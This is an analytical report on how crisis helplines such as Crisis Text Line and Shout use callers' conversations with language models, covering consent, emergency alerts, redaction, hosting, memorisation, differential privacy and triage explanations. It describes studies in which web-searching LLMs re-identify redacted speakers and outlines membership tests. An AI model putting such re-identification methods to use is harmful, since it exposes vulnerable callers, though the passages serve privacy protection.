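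Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement the same day and asked Loris to delete the data. In *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service*, the organization also announced a plain summary at the top of its terms and promised to look for better ways to obtain consent. In hindsight, boyd would have voted against creating Loris.

Three years later, the helpline's chief executive defended its practice in the same journal, in *Response From Crisis Text Line* (Trujillo, 2025). She writes that the helpline has never made money from information that identifies people and gained nothing financially from Loris. She points to three protections: every caller gets a link to the policy at the start, anyone can have their data deleted by texting one word, and an ethics board reviews research. Outside researchers answer to the board at their own institution, and since 2023 a board has also overseen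 the helpline's in-house research.

These are real protections, but they would probably not have prevented the Loris arrangement. The link and the deletion word were already part of the service, and few callers can have understood from a link that a customer service company might use their conversations. Nobody had shown the ethics committee the plan, so it couldn't object. Trujillo's point about identifying information also doesn't answer EPIC's objection, which was to commercial use of the conversations even after redaction. The 2026 policy still lets the helpline share data that doesn't identify callers "for any reason", so it would permit another such arrangement.

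### Shout and the 10.8 million messages

Shout's case involved university research instead of a company, but Shout had also made callers a promise. The promise on its website in March 2020 was that "individual conversations cannot and will not ever be shared". The helpline had removed this sentence by late 2021, according to The New Daily's *Royals' mental health helpline exposed user conversations*, which drew on reporting by the Guardian.

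In December 2021, Liu, Peach and colleagues at Imperial College London and Mental Health Innovations published *Listening to Mental Health Crisis Needs at Scale*, a study of 271,445 Shout conversations containing 10,809,178 messages. They explain that the charity first removed names, phone numbers and addresses by checking the text against a word list. Researchers could read the result only on a secure server, after training in security and ethics. Imperial's ethics committee approved the study and did not require written consent from callers' parents or guardians. The conversations date from February 2018 to 3 April 2020, so at least some of these callers contacted Shout while the promise was on its website.

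The researchers further trained an existing language model on the conversations, then taught it to recognise the stage a conversation had reached, label behaviour such as expressing distress, and infer whether a caller was 13 or under, autistic or non-binary. Its accuracy for each of these three characteristics was about 95%, adjusted for how rare they are. The aim was benign. Shout wanted to know whom it was reaching, and only 13.75% of conversations had a completed survey. But the model also inferred these characteristics for callers who had chosen not to answer the survey.

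Shout (2022) responded to the criticism by saying that it removed identifying details before sharing data and that, "as such", researchers could not access complete conversations. This is misleading at best, because Liu and colleagues describe classifying full conversations, and a conversation without names and addresses still contains nearly everything the caller said. The UK's data protection regulator was reportedly assessing whether Shout had mishandled the data.

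Shout's 2026 notice is much clearer. In it, Shout tells callers that it shares redacted conversation data with selected academic and other partners, analyses first messages to rank the queue, and uses conversations to develop new tools. Shout keeps messages and phone numbers for up to seven years after the last contact, and redacted data indefinitely. The notice no longer includes a promise that conversations will stay within the helpline.

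The research has also grown. Imperial College London's *Part 6*, an appendix to a report on young callers, describes a dataset of almost 3.5 million conversations between March 2018 and December 2025. A code replaces each phone number and lets researchers link repeated contacts from the same person. Its analyses use survey answers, conversation times and counsellors' labels, which reveal less than the messages. The analyses still cover many children. In 2025, about 9% of callers who gave their age were 13 or under.

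### Whether someone in crisis can agree to other uses

People in crisis can usually consent to a conversation with a counsellor, because they know roughly what a helpline does, want that help, and can end the conversation. Their agreement to secondary uses of their data, meaning anything beyond helping them, is much weaker. They did not come for those uses, would have to read a policy to find out about them, and may lose help if they refuse. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Politico that Crisis Text Line might have legal consent but questioned whether it had "actual meaningful, emotional, fully understood consent". Even boyd, who defends most of the helpline's uses of data, holds that accepting terms of service isn't consent, and advised colleagues to assume that nobody would read them.

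The argument is even stronger for children, who may not understand what research or a commercial licence involves. Reierson also applies it to counsellors, who write much of every conversation. Trujillo replies that volunteers always had to accept a general policy that disclosed research, and that the helpline added a shorter policy for volunteers in 2021. Reierson dates the volunteers' terms to October 2022 and points out that they applied only from then on.

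This is a convincing case against treating a link as informed consent to research or product development. Something other than consent might still justify some secondary uses. Defenders of these uses have offered three replies.

One reply is that research on redacted conversations saves lives. It plausibly could, and Pisani and colleagues argue that researchers have a duty to help put such data to good use, with ethics boards as the safeguard. But the evidence from these two helplines is thin. Crisis Text Line's best example is its ranking algorithm, which it described in 2022 as "86% effective" at identifying callers at imminent risk. That was an internal use, and the figure doesn't include how many callers the algorithm flagged wrongly. The 2021 Shout study showed that a model could label conversations, but left predicting suicide risk to future work. Mental Health Innovations' *Shout's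 role in UK suicide prevention* estimates how many lives the helpline saves, but credits the service itself, not research on its conversations. The reply hardly applies to Loris, since customer service software could have helped callers only indirectly, by providing money, and the money never arrived.

Redaction doesn't fully resolve the objection either. In *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent*, Eysenbach (2025) notes that ethics boards routinely waive consent for redacted data. He is the editor of the journal that published the exchange, and he largely defends the 2019 paper. But he also cites a 2024 article, co-written by that paper's lead author, Pisani, which argues that redaction may not be enough for vulnerable groups, and that researchers should let people withdraw their data and give them a say in how studies work.

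Another reply is that the law allows helplines to use data on grounds other than consent. Shout's change in 2023 shows how this can work, and it avoids having to pretend that callers have read the terms. But a helpline that uses another legal ground still has to keep its promises. If Shout had done so in 2020, it would still have told callers that nobody would share their conversations. In the United States, showing that a use is lawful does even less to justify it because, as Reierson notes, the law doesn't generally require consent for research on data that a private organisation holds. Sharing data with Loris may well have been lawful, but the helpline still decided that it had been wrong.

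The third and most promising reply is that helplines can ask for consent later, when the caller is calmer and has already had help. The caller could then refuse without losing anything, and both helplines already send a survey after the conversation, which could include a question about consent. The usual objection is that few people would answer and that those who did would be unrepresentative. Shout's data partly supports this. Liu and colleagues estimate that autistic and non-binary callers were five times as common among survey respondents as among all callers.

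Even so, asking later might have been enough for much of the Shout study. If callers had agreed to research as often as they completed the survey, the researchers would have had about 37,000 conversations. They taught the model to recognise stages and behaviour from only 169 conversations, and callers' characteristics from conversations with completed surveys. They needed the full set mainly for the additional general training and for estimating the make-up of all callers. A helpline could reserve unconsented data for questions that need it and have an ethics board judge each case. For a commercial product like Loris, it could use only the conversations of people who agreed, and if almost nobody did, that would be a good reason not to build the product.

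Asking for consent after the conversation also has risks. A parent or partner with access to the caller's phone may see a message about the conversation, and some callers won't want a reminder. Asking at the end of the conversation would avoid some of these problems, but the caller might not be much calmer by then.

### What callers say they would accept

The best survey evidence comes from Australia, though it predates ChatGPT. *Consumer Perspectives on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology and Automation* (Ma, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2022) reports a phone survey of 1,300 members of the public in late 2019 and an online survey, which ended in June 2020, of 553 people who had previously contacted Lifeline, the national helpline. The researchers asked whether people would support Lifeline using technology such as AI to collect information about callers, for example to measure distress,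 so that counsellors could tailor their help.

About a third opposed this and a fifth supported it. Roughly half said they would be less likely to use Lifeline if it introduced such technology. Past callers and the general public gave similar answers once the researchers had adjusted for differences such as age. People aged 35 and over were somewhat more opposed than younger adults.

Most people who said they would avoid the service wanted to talk to a human and not a machine, even though the question began by saying that a real person always answers and that the technology would help counsellors. Concerns about privacy came second, far behind. The figures therefore probably overstate how many people would avoid a helpline where a model worked only in the background. They also measure what people expect to do, and someone in a crisis may contact the helpline anyway.

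But a helpline can't assume that callers will read its reassurances more carefully than these respondents read the question. According to Neville, telling people about AI can reduce their trust, but the damage may be worse if they find out later. Koko, an online peer support platform, caused an outcry when it used an LLM to rewrite messages to people seeking help without getting their informed consent. Helplines can at least give callers different options. Trans Lifeline, for example, tells callers that machine learning does not shape its support.

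The Lifeline survey asked only about helping callers, not about research or commercial products. Eysenbach cites a study from 12 European countries in which people generally distrusted commercial uses of health data more than pure research. This fits the reaction to the two cases, but it doesn't show that helpline callers are content to have their conversations used for research. Helplines often decide this for them. Lifeline gave researchers all 20,569 answered online chats from April to June 2023, with identifying details removed, for *Changes in Mental State for Help-Seekers of Lifeline Australia's Online Chat Service*.

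### When a helpline sends help without agreement

Helpline confidentiality has always allowed some sharing of what callers say. CALM, another British helpline, promises in its *Helpline confidentiality policy* to keep details within the team that runs the service unless circumstances are exceptional. The main exception is a danger to life. Helplines may also have to report abuse, particularly of children.

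Crisis Text Line may pass a caller's details to emergency services if it believes this will prevent death or serious injury. According to its policy, it won't necessarily do this when a caller says they feel suicidal. It may do so if, for example, the caller has the intent, desire and ability to attempt suicide, plans to act soon, and can't or won't work towards a safer state. Shout first tries to agree a safety plan with the caller. If that fails, a clinician (a qualified mental health professional) may share the caller's details with the police, an ambulance service or social services.

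This is possible because an anonymous caller is often anonymous only to the counsellor. Shout's counsellors can't see phone numbers, but the helpline stores them. Some helplines hold less information. CALM's *Helpline privacy policy* states that its staff neither see nor record callers' numbers, so they would probably have to learn from the caller where to send help.

Emergency intervention without consent is easier to defend than research or product development without consent, because it is meant to save the caller's life and there may be no time to persuade them. Even boyd, who takes consent seriously, supports such intervention when death is imminent, but wants the helpline to rely less on emergency services. Intervention can also do harm. One past Lifeline caller in the Australian survey feared that automatic detection of distress would trigger an alert and bring police or an ambulance,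 causing further trauma to someone who only wanted a person to listen.

A model's flag could be used to prompt the counsellor to ask another question, to bring in a supervisor, or to alert emergency services directly. The first two uses leave the decision with someone who can talk to the caller. Both helplines' 2026 policies mention automatic analysis of callers' messages for deciding who gets help first, and under Shout's, a clinician is the person who may contact emergency services. A caller who had read either policy would therefore have no reason to expect a model to alert emergency services directly.

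A direct alert would also produce many mistakes. If high-risk callers are as rare as they may be in Hangzhou, about nine in ten flags could be wrong even with a fairly accurate model. In a queue, a wrong flag means someone gets help sooner than necessary and others wait a little longer. If each flag sent out an emergency team, most visits would go to people who weren't at high risk. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more people in danger. The model also can't judge from a caller's first messages whether they will work with a counsellor to stay safe, because no counsellor has yet tried to work with them.

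Few people seem willing to let a model act without their permission when it detects a risk. Iris Telehealth, a company that sells remote mental health care, surveyed 1,000 Americans for *AI Mental Health Crisis Detection*. Only 22% would trust AI to connect them to a professional without their explicit permission in that situation, and another 32% wanted AI to notify them and let them decide. The questions weren't about helplines, and people who have already asked for help may feel differently. But support for automatic emergency alerts is unlikely to be higher, because sending the police is far more intrusive than connecting someone to a professional.

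Flags on finished conversations are harder to handle. By the time a model detects a warning sign that the counsellor missed, the caller has gone, and a clinician may have to choose between sending a message that might get no reply and sending help to someone who might no longer be in danger. A helpline that runs a model over past conversations needs to decide beforehand which flags justify contacting a caller again, and tell callers that it may do so.

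## Keeping conversations private: redaction, hosting and training

A helpline that adds a language model usually has more copies of each conversation, and it has to protect all of them, whatever its callers have agreed to. The table shows the path of a phone call through such a system. Texts and web chats take the same path without the audio.

| Step | What exists | Who can read it | How it can leak |
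|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The caller's voice, phone number and time of contact | Supervisors, technical staff, perhaps the phone supplier | Someone recognises the voice or copies the file |
| Transcription | The full text | Also the transcription company, if the helpline uses one | The company keeps the audio or the text |
| Redaction | A copy without the identifying details that software or a person found | Researchers and developers | A missed name, or a story that someone recognises |
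| Model's input | The conversation, instructions and perhaps examples from other calls | Whoever runs the model | The host stores it, or an intruder reads it |
| Model's output | A flag, summary or suggested reply | The counsellor and supervisors | A summary repeats a name, or a suggestion contains another caller's details |
| Logs | Requests, answers and error messages | Technical staff and the host | Nobody remembers that these copies exist |
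| Training | Many conversations in one place, then a model that has learned from them | Developers, and anyone who can use or copy the model | Someone steals the file, or the model repeats part of it |
| Deletion | Whatever the helpline failed to find | Anyone with access to old backups or shared copies | The caller believes that the conversation is gone |

Even if a transcript is redacted, the details stored with it, such as a phone number, can identify the caller. *Developing Recommendations to Improve Crisis Line Supports for Public Safety Personnel* lists what Talk Suicide Canada, the predecessor of Canada's 9-8-8 helpline, routinely collected. Each record could include the caller's phone number, age, gender and province, the time and length of the contact, the result of the risk assessment, the responder's notes and a transcript.

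Some copies of conversations are easy to overlook, such as those in a model's instructions. Deng and colleagues improved several models by adding four worked examples to the instructions. The examples were redacted transcripts of real calls from 2022, so each request included four other callers' conversations as well as the one the model was assessing. Invented examples avoid this. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes a free redaction tool whose instructions contain 40 short fictional notes. Its detectors also pass on only the position and type of each identifier, not the words themselves, so error messages and logs can't contain a caller's name.

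A search index of helpline chats is another copy of them, so a helpline that keeps one has to protect it like the chats themselves. Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, tested an open model on chats from krisenchat, a German helpline for people up to 25. To find the passages relevant to each question, their system built an index by cutting each caller's chat history into overlapping pieces and turning these into lists of numbers.

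### Recordings and voices

People can recognise the voice of someone they know, and increasingly software can too. Ma and colleagues point out that nobody can edit a recording to hide the speaker's identity the way they can edit a text. Their project with Lebanon's national helpline kept all the audio inside the service. A speech recognition model on the helpline's own machines transcribed the calls, and a second model removed the names of people, places and organisations. The team also removed phone numbers from the file names, where they are easy to miss. The researchers received only the redacted text.

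Under this arrangement, the researchers couldn't hear the caller's tone or check the transcripts against the audio. They never measured how many words the speech recognition got wrong, and someone at the helpline would have to transcribe a sample by hand to find out. The written descriptions of voice that Chiba and colleagues added to their transcripts could be a reasonable compromise, since a note such as "sobbing" can be shared outside the helpline without identifying anyone. Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026) mention in *DialogPII* that the redacted transcript could also be turned back into speech with a synthetic voice, but this would remove vocal cues such as sobbing.

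### How redaction works and how much it misses

Redaction software usually combines several methods. Fixed rules catch details with a regular format, such as email addresses. Word lists catch known names, which is how Shout prepared the conversations that Liu and colleagues studied. But word lists can't distinguish a friend called Rose from the flower, and they miss misspelled names. Entity recognition handles these cases better because a model uses context to label each word as part of a name, a place or a date, or as none of these. The software then replaces the labelled words with a marker such as NAME or with an invented substitute.

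Burkin's tool runs several detectors side by side and removes everything that any of them finds. If one detector fails, the tool returns nothing, so a crash can't be mistaken for a text with nothing to remove. One of the detectors is an LLM small enough to run on a single graphics card.

Neither Ma and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues report how many identifiers their redaction missed, so the best figures come from medical notes. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (Palacios, Neeley and colleagues, 2026) compared LLMs with older tools on 100 notes from a children's cancer service. *Morpheus* (2026) used 500 Greek hospital notes to test a redaction engine that runs entirely on local machines.

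| Study | Text | Tool | Identifiers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burkin | Nursing notes | Local LLM with fixed rules and a medical entity recogniser | 1.1% |
| Burkin | Nursing notes | Local LLM with fixed rules only | 3.5% |
| Burkin | Discharge summaries, with invented names filled in | Local LLM with fixed rules and a medical entity recogniser | 4.7% |
| Burkin | The same summaries | Stanford/Penn, an open model trained on medical notes | About 26% |
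| Palacios and colleagues | Children's cancer notes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.0% |
| Palacios and colleagues | The same notes | Stanford's TiDE, without its usual list of patients' details | 24.1% |
| *Morpheus* | Greek hospital notes | Local engine | 1.5% of direct identifiers, 6.6% of indirect ones |

If a conversation contains ten identifiers and a tool misses each one independently 1.1% of the time, at least one will remain in about one conversation in ten. At a 4% miss rate, at least one will remain in about one in three. The tool with the lowest miss rate also removed a lot of harmless text, since only about 54% of the passages it took out of the nursing notes were identifiers. Burkin had the LLM check its own findings and drop the mistakes, but it then discarded about a quarter of the true identifiers.

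Helpline conversations are probably harder to redact than hospital notes because callers write informally and speech recognition garbles names. Roller and colleagues trained a model to find and classify identifiers using invented dialogues in 11 languages, including therapy sessions and emergency calls. Its average F1 score was 0.89 on written dialogues, and a second version, trained and tested on speech transcripts, scored 0.86. On ten real phone calls between friends and relatives, the second version scored 0.73, or 0.84 if it only had to find an identifier and not name its type. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found 159 names left in online tutoring chats that a company had already redacted with Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool. More than 90% of what Presidio had removed as phone numbers wasn't identifying, presumably because the chats were full of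 arithmetic.

Local knowledge also helps with redaction. Of the 211 identifiers that Claude missed in one run on the cancer notes, 61 were specific to the hospital, mostly abbreviations of its name. When Palacios and colleagues listed such categories in the instructions, Claude caught 48 of the 61. A town's helpline could do the same with local schools and youth clubs. A national helpline would struggle to do this, because callers use thousands of local nicknames that no one at the helpline has heard.

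Manual checking helps, and Deng and colleagues had people check every transcript. But their 540 calls came to nearly 300 hours of audio, and few helplines could do this for every call. People also miss things. In the cancer notes, the LLMs removed 414 details that the trained human annotators hadn't marked. An expert reviewed 49 of these and judged them all to be real identifiers. Redaction probably works best when software goes first and people then check a random sample, plus any text about to leave the helpline.

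### When the story identifies the caller

Redaction tools can also do their job well and still leave a caller recognisable. Suppose a girl sends this invented message:

> Hi, I'm Maren Holt, I'm 16. I can't face Eastbrook School tomorrow. Ever since dad's lorry went through the ice in March everyone stares at me, and I'm the only girl on the wrestling team so I can't exactly hide. Mum's on nights at EGH till Friday so I'm on my own. If I stop answering, text my brother Jonas.

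A good entity recogniser might produce this:

> Hi, I'm NAME 1, I'm AGE. I can't face SCHOOL tomorrow. Ever since dad's lorry went through the ice in March everyone stares at me, and I'm the only girl on the wrestling team so I can't exactly hide. Mum's on nights at EGH till Friday so I'm on my own. If I stop answering text my brother NAME 2.

The tool has found four identifiers and missed the hospital's abbreviation. Removing the abbreviation would barely help, because anyone at the school would recognise the girl from the lorry or the wrestling team, and a stranger could search local news for the accident and find the father's name. Palacios and colleagues cite a study of hospital records from Washington State that contained no names or addresses. News reports were enough to match 35 of 81 named patients to their records.

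A person or a model could rewrite the message more thoroughly:

> I can't face school tomorrow. Since something happened to a parent this year, people stare at me, and I stand out there anyway. I'm on my own for the next few nights.

The redacted message is much safer to share, and it still shows that she is alone at night, which matters for a risk assessment. But it omits the accident, her age and the brother who could help. A tool that removed every date might also remove "till Friday". A model that assesses risk during a conversation should therefore normally read the original message, on a system that the helpline trusts. Redaction is better suited to copies that leave that system.

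Replacing identifiers with plausible invented ones has an advantage over replacing them with markers, because a real name that the tool missed no longer stands out. *SurrogateShield (2026)* reports a trial in which Claude tried to recover the original details from 100 messages treated this way and recovered none. However, working out who is speaking from the rest of the story is much easier than guessing a deleted name from the text alone.

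Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested this with LLMs that could search the web. They wrote 822 artificial interviews about work, based on real people who had publicly identified themselves on Reddit, and removed the direct identifiers. The five best model configurations each named the right person in 47–48% of cases. The researchers then masked all the remaining named entities in a sample of the interviews that models could solve. At least one model still identified 85% of these people. Swapping identifying details for false ones worked better and halved the average accuracy.

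Guesses that the six strongest configurations with web access rated as highly confident were right 89–97% of the time. An attacker could therefore run a model over a large set of conversations and look only at the confident answers.

Most callers are much harder to find than these people, who had public profiles and often public careers. When Wen and Li examined 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had released without names, they could verify matches for only 43, or 3.4%. But the person most likely to search for a caller may be a parent, classmate or ex-partner, who already knows the story and doesn't need the web. None of the redaction figures above measures this danger. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* makes the same point about its own scores, because the remaining risk depends on what the text still contains and how unusual it is.

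Helplines can reduce this risk by limiting who reads the redacted text. For *The Use of Crisis Services Following the Mass School Shooting in Uvalde*, researchers worked on a remote server that Crisis Text Line controlled, and they planned to delete the data after the project. A helpline should be equally careful about giving its model web access, because a search query could send a caller's details to another company.

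### An outside provider or the helpline's own machines

A helpline can send conversations to a company that runs a model, or run an open model (one whose parameters anyone can download) on its own machines. Data terms vary widely between providers and even between one provider's products. According to *Exploring the application of large language models in coding the experiencing scale*, a study of psychotherapy transcripts, ChatGPT's operator may store data for up to 30 days and disclose it in some circumstances, such as a legal request. Palacios and colleagues used models on Amazon's cloud under a contract that prohibited keeping the text or training on it.

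Some projects have had weaker protection. For *Large Language Models for Psychiatric Diagnosis Based on Multicenter Real-World Clinical Records*, researchers sent redacted psychiatric records to an outside LLM over an encrypted connection, with their ethics board's approval but no formal data processing agreement. They had checked 500 of the records by hand and found possible indirect identifiers in seven. Encryption in transit protects the text from eavesdroppers, but the company running the LLM still receives it in readable form.

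A provider's promise to keep no data, usually called zero data retention, is worth having because, if the provider honours it, a later thief, court or owner has nothing to obtain. But the text still passes through the provider's machines, and the helpline usually can't check what happens there. The promise also doesn't cover the helpline's own logs.

A helpline that runs the model on its own servers does not have to trust an outside provider with its conversations. But it becomes responsible for installing security updates, fixing broken hardware at any hour and having enough capacity for a sudden surge in demand. A small charity may well protect a server less competently than a large cloud company would, so local hosting is clearly safer only if a qualified person is paid to maintain it.

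Cost used to be a stronger objection to running models locally. Blanco-Cuaresma (2024), in *Psychological Assessments with Large Language Models*, used models with 7 billion parameters on an ordinary laptop to pick out passages in Reddit posts that supported a given suicide risk level. This took about 15 seconds per post, which would be slow for a busy queue but fine for checking finished conversations. Burkin's more capable model needed a desktop computer with a 16 GB graphics card and took less than half a second per nursing note.

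PsyCrisisBench, the test built from calls to the Hangzhou helpline, gives the best indication of how much accuracy a helpline would lose by using an open model. The figures are F1 scores, and the last column is for an open model with only 1.5 billion parameters that Deng and colleagues fine-tuned on 520 earlier calls.

| Question | Best closed model | Best open model | Small fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
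| Depressed mood | 0.709 | 0.679 | 0.805 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 0.880 | 0.878 | 0.893 |
| Suicide plan | 0.779 | 0.773 | 0.753 |
| High risk overall | 0.904 | 0.907 | 0.886 |

The best open models matched the closed ones on everything except mood. The small fine-tuned model beat every model that worked from instructions alone on mood and suicidal thoughts, although its lead on suicidal thoughts could be due to chance. It had the advantage of training on the same helpline's labels, and another helpline would need to train its own version. Still, these results make it hard to argue that a helpline must send calls to an outside company to get an accurate risk assessment. Testing the closed models also reduced callers' privacy, because the researchers had to send redacted helpline transcripts to the companies' servers.

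Compression makes local hosting cheaper by storing a model's parameters less precisely. It cut the average peak memory of QwQ-32B, the best open model for overall risk, from 31.3 to 9.5 GB. These figures are probably per graphics card, since the researchers' machine had two, and 32 billion parameters at the usual two bytes each take up about 64 GB. If so, a helpline would need about 19 GB for the compressed model, which a single high-end consumer card can provide. In tests without worked examples, the model's F1 score for overall risk fell from 0.882 to 0.857 after compression, and the other three scores hardly changed. The drop could be due to chance, but a helpline would want to know whether the compressed model missed more callers at risk or wrongly flagged more who were not.

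### Aselo's data rules

Aselo is an open-source contact centre platform that many helplines for children use. *Tech Matters' Designing Trustworthy AI for Helplines for Automated Data Entry* describes the rules Aselo's developers followed when they added tools for summarising conversations and choosing issue categories.

Under these rules, each helpline owns its data, and the developers worked only with helplines that had explicitly opted in. The developers told them how the data would be used and who would have access. They redacted conversations before any experiment and used small datasets. OpenAI, whose models they used, agreed not to retain any data and donated credits for the project. Tech Matters now plans to test models hosted entirely on its own infrastructure.

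This order of protections is sensible because if one fails, the others still limit the damage. If redaction misses a name, for example, zero retention should keep the provider from storing it. But the rules don't resolve the problem of consent, because the helpline opts in, not the caller. Tech Matters also describes its entity recognition tools as high-performing without publishing a miss rate, so it is hard for a helpline to judge how much depends on OpenAI's promise.

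### What a model can remember

Deng and colleagues recommend that institutions fine-tune a small open model on their own past conversations and then compress it, partly to preserve privacy. This keeps the conversations away from outside providers, but the fine-tuned model may retain some of the callers' words.

Models memorise text because training makes the sentences they are trained on more probable. With common phrases, the model is just learning the language. But if it sees an unusual sentence several times, it may learn the sentence itself, and someone who types the beginning may get the rest. *SurrogateShield* cites work by Carlini and colleagues showing that people can prompt LLMs to reproduce parts of their training data. Memorisation is a particular risk with small training sets, because developers usually train on them several times over.

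The training task also affects privacy. Ma and colleagues trained their models on a few hundred calls, for up to ten passes, but adjusted each model only according to whether its one-word answer about risk was right, not how well it predicted the caller's words. A model trained this way is much less likely to recite a conversation than one trained to write replies or imitate callers. It could still respond differently to calls it was trained on, for instance by answering with unusual confidence.

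Testers can check for memorisation by adding an invented sentence, such as "my locker code is 4471", to a few conversations before training. After training, they compare the probabilities the model assigns to each of the 10,000 possible codes. If 4471 ranks near the top, the model has memorised it, and has probably memorised some real details too.

A membership test checks whether a particular conversation was in the training set. The tester measures how well the model predicts that conversation before and after fine-tuning, then does the same for similar conversations that the model never saw. An unusually large improvement suggests that the conversation was in the set. To show how serious the leak is, the tester reports how many training conversations the test identifies while wrongly flagging very few others, because an average over all conversations can hide near-perfect results on a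 handful of unusual ones.

In a membership test, the comparison conversations need to come from the same period and kind of caller as the training conversations. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned their model on calls from 2022 and tested it on calls from 2023. That was a good way to measure accuracy, but a membership test comparing the two years might only detect which events callers were talking about.

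Anyone who learns that a person's conversation was in a helpline's training set also learns that the person contacted the helpline. About half of the 520 calls in the Hangzhou training set were high-risk. Neither Deng and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues report a test of memorisation or membership, so how much their models retained is unknown. A helpline that fine-tunes a model should run both tests before sharing it, and should assume that an outsider who obtains the full model can learn more about the training conversations than one who sees only its flags.

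### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a trained model. Take two training sets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them lacks a single protected unit, such as a message or a caller. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models and whichever of the two sets comes first,

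Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how far apart the two probabilities can be, so a smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which that limit fails. In practice, software caps how far each unit can move the model's parameters at each training step, then adds enough random noise to hide a movement of that size.

The formula limits what a membership test can reveal. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a caller's data was in the training set, and δ is small enough to ignore. With an ε of 0.1, nothing the attacker learns from the model can justify raising that estimate above about 52%. With an ε of 1, the limit is 73%, and with an ε of 8, it is 99.97%.

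The strength of the guarantee depends on what counts as one unit. If the unit is a message, the guarantee only hides whether a single message was in the set, and a caller who sent k messages has a weaker guarantee of k × ε. In the krisenchat sample that Thomas and colleagues studied, the median caller had sent 74 messages in the lowest risk group and 370 in the highest. An ε of 0.1 per message looks strict, but it becomes 7.4 for the first caller and 37 for the second. Both values are too high to give useful protection, and the caller at higher risk would be the less protected of the two.

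The unit has to be the caller rather than the conversation, because the same two groups had medians of 7 and 33 sessions. It must include every contact the caller has made and the counsellor's side of each conversation, which often repeats what the caller said. The helpline therefore needs to know which contacts came from the same person. It can do this by replacing each phone number with a code, as in the Shout dataset that Imperial College London described, but someone who changes numbers will count as two people. The helpline also has to guard the list that links codes to numbers, which is itself a privacy risk.

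Noise makes a model less accurate, especially when the training set is small. A helpline could add very little noise when publishing the share of 520 callers who mentioned loneliness, because one caller changes that figure by only about 0.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning adjusts millions of parameters over many steps, and the noise needed to hide one caller among 520 throughout that process may leave little for the model to learn from. Differential privacy is therefore more realistic for a service with hundreds of thousands of callers than for a local helpline. It also does not protect the conversation that a model is currently reading.

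### Invented conversations

A helpline can avoid these problems by training a model on invented conversations. Crisis Text Line did this for a simulator that lets new counsellors practise difficult conversations. According to *ZenML's LLM-Powered Crisis Counselor Training and Conversation Simulation (2024)*, a summary of marketing material from the software company Databricks, the helpline's clinical staff wrote role-plays, and developers fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model, on them. More than 50 volunteers and clinicians had reportedly used the simulator. It can't reveal a real caller's words unless staff put them in a role-play.

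A model trained on real conversations may copy details from them into the synthetic ones it writes, so the helpline should test its output for memorisation before sharing it. Shout's simulator carries this risk because it learned from real conversations, although they were redacted, while Crisis Text Line's avoids it. A helpline could also apply differential privacy at the level of the caller when training the model.

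Invented conversations tend to be less varied than real ones. People who reviewed Roller and colleagues' translated dialogues, most of which a Gemini model had written, complained of repeated names, similar plots and stereotyped families. They rated the variety of names and other details only 3.5 out of 5. Clinical staff can write more convincing callers, but they will write the kinds they remember. This weakness is tolerable in a training exercise, where a supervisor can add harder cases. It would be much more serious in a model that assesses risk, because the model may miss the kinds of callers nobody thought to invent.

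### Deleting a caller from a trained model

Callers to Crisis Text Line can text DELETE to request deletion, which Trujillo writes covers conversation records and contact details. A thorough deletion would also have to reach the search index, the logs, the backups and any worked examples in a model's instructions. Redacted copies are harder to delete. The helpline can find them if it has kept a code that links them to a phone number, but if it destroyed the link to protect callers' privacy, it can no longer tell which copy belongs to the person asking.

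Removing a conversation from the training set stops future models from learning from it but does not affect models already trained on it. Crisis Text Line required Loris to return or delete the data, for example, but Trujillo does not mention any models that Loris had built with them. A data-sharing contract should also specify what will happen to such models.

The only certain way to remove a caller's influence from a model is to retrain it without their calls. Retraining a general-purpose LLM would be far too expensive, but a helpline that fine-tunes one only has to repeat the fine-tuning. Ma and colleagues left the original models unchanged and trained small add-ons, which a helpline could rebuild from a few hundred calls at modest cost. It could collect deletion requests and retrain every month or so. A service with a much larger training set could divide its callers into groups, train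 a separate model on each, and combine the models' answers. A deletion would then require retraining only one model, though each would have less training data.

Other methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the finished model to weaken what it learned from particular records. They are faster but harder to trust, because even if the model passes a membership test afterwards, a better test might still find a trace of those records. If the helpline trained the model with differential privacy, using a small ε for each caller, the model would behave almost as if that caller had never been in the training set, so there would be much less to remove.

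A helpline that retrains its models regularly can tell callers that their conversation will disappear from its own records within a stated number of days and from its models at the next retraining. It can also tell them that it can't recall copies it has already given to others unless its contracts allow it to.

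## Making a triage decision interpretable

When a model reads a conversation and rates the caller "high risk", someone has to decide what to do. The rating alone gives them little basis for that decision, so developers often add an explanation. A decision is interpretable if a competent reader can follow the reasons for it and check them. An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the decision. An explanation can be easy to follow without being faithful, because a language model can write sensible reasons that had no effect on its rating.

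### Who needs the reasons

The counsellor needs to know what to do next. If the flag comes with the sentence that triggered it, such as "I've found someone to take the dog", the counsellor can ask about it in the next message. The counsellor must also be able to dismiss a wrong flag quickly. *Automating multi-label crisis detection in psychological support hotlines with pre-trained models* (Rao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) puts high-risk calls at about 1.5% of all calls to the Hangzhou helpline, so most flags there would probably be false alarms.

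A supervisor deciding whether to overrule the model needs more detail, including what the model may have missed, and usually has a few minutes to read it.

Callers are in the weakest position, because they rarely know that a model has rated them. But if a flag contributes to a police visit, the caller may want to contest the flag, and for that they need to know every reason that was enough by itself to justify the rating. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), a study of how LLMs explain refused requests, warns that a correct but incomplete explanation can mislead people. If two separate reasons each justify a refusal and the explanation gives only one, a person who fixes that one will still be refused.

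An auditor looks for patterns of error across thousands of decisions, such as whether the model misses older men or flags everyone who swears. Individually written paragraphs are hard to compare at that scale, so the auditor needs short reasons in a uniform format.

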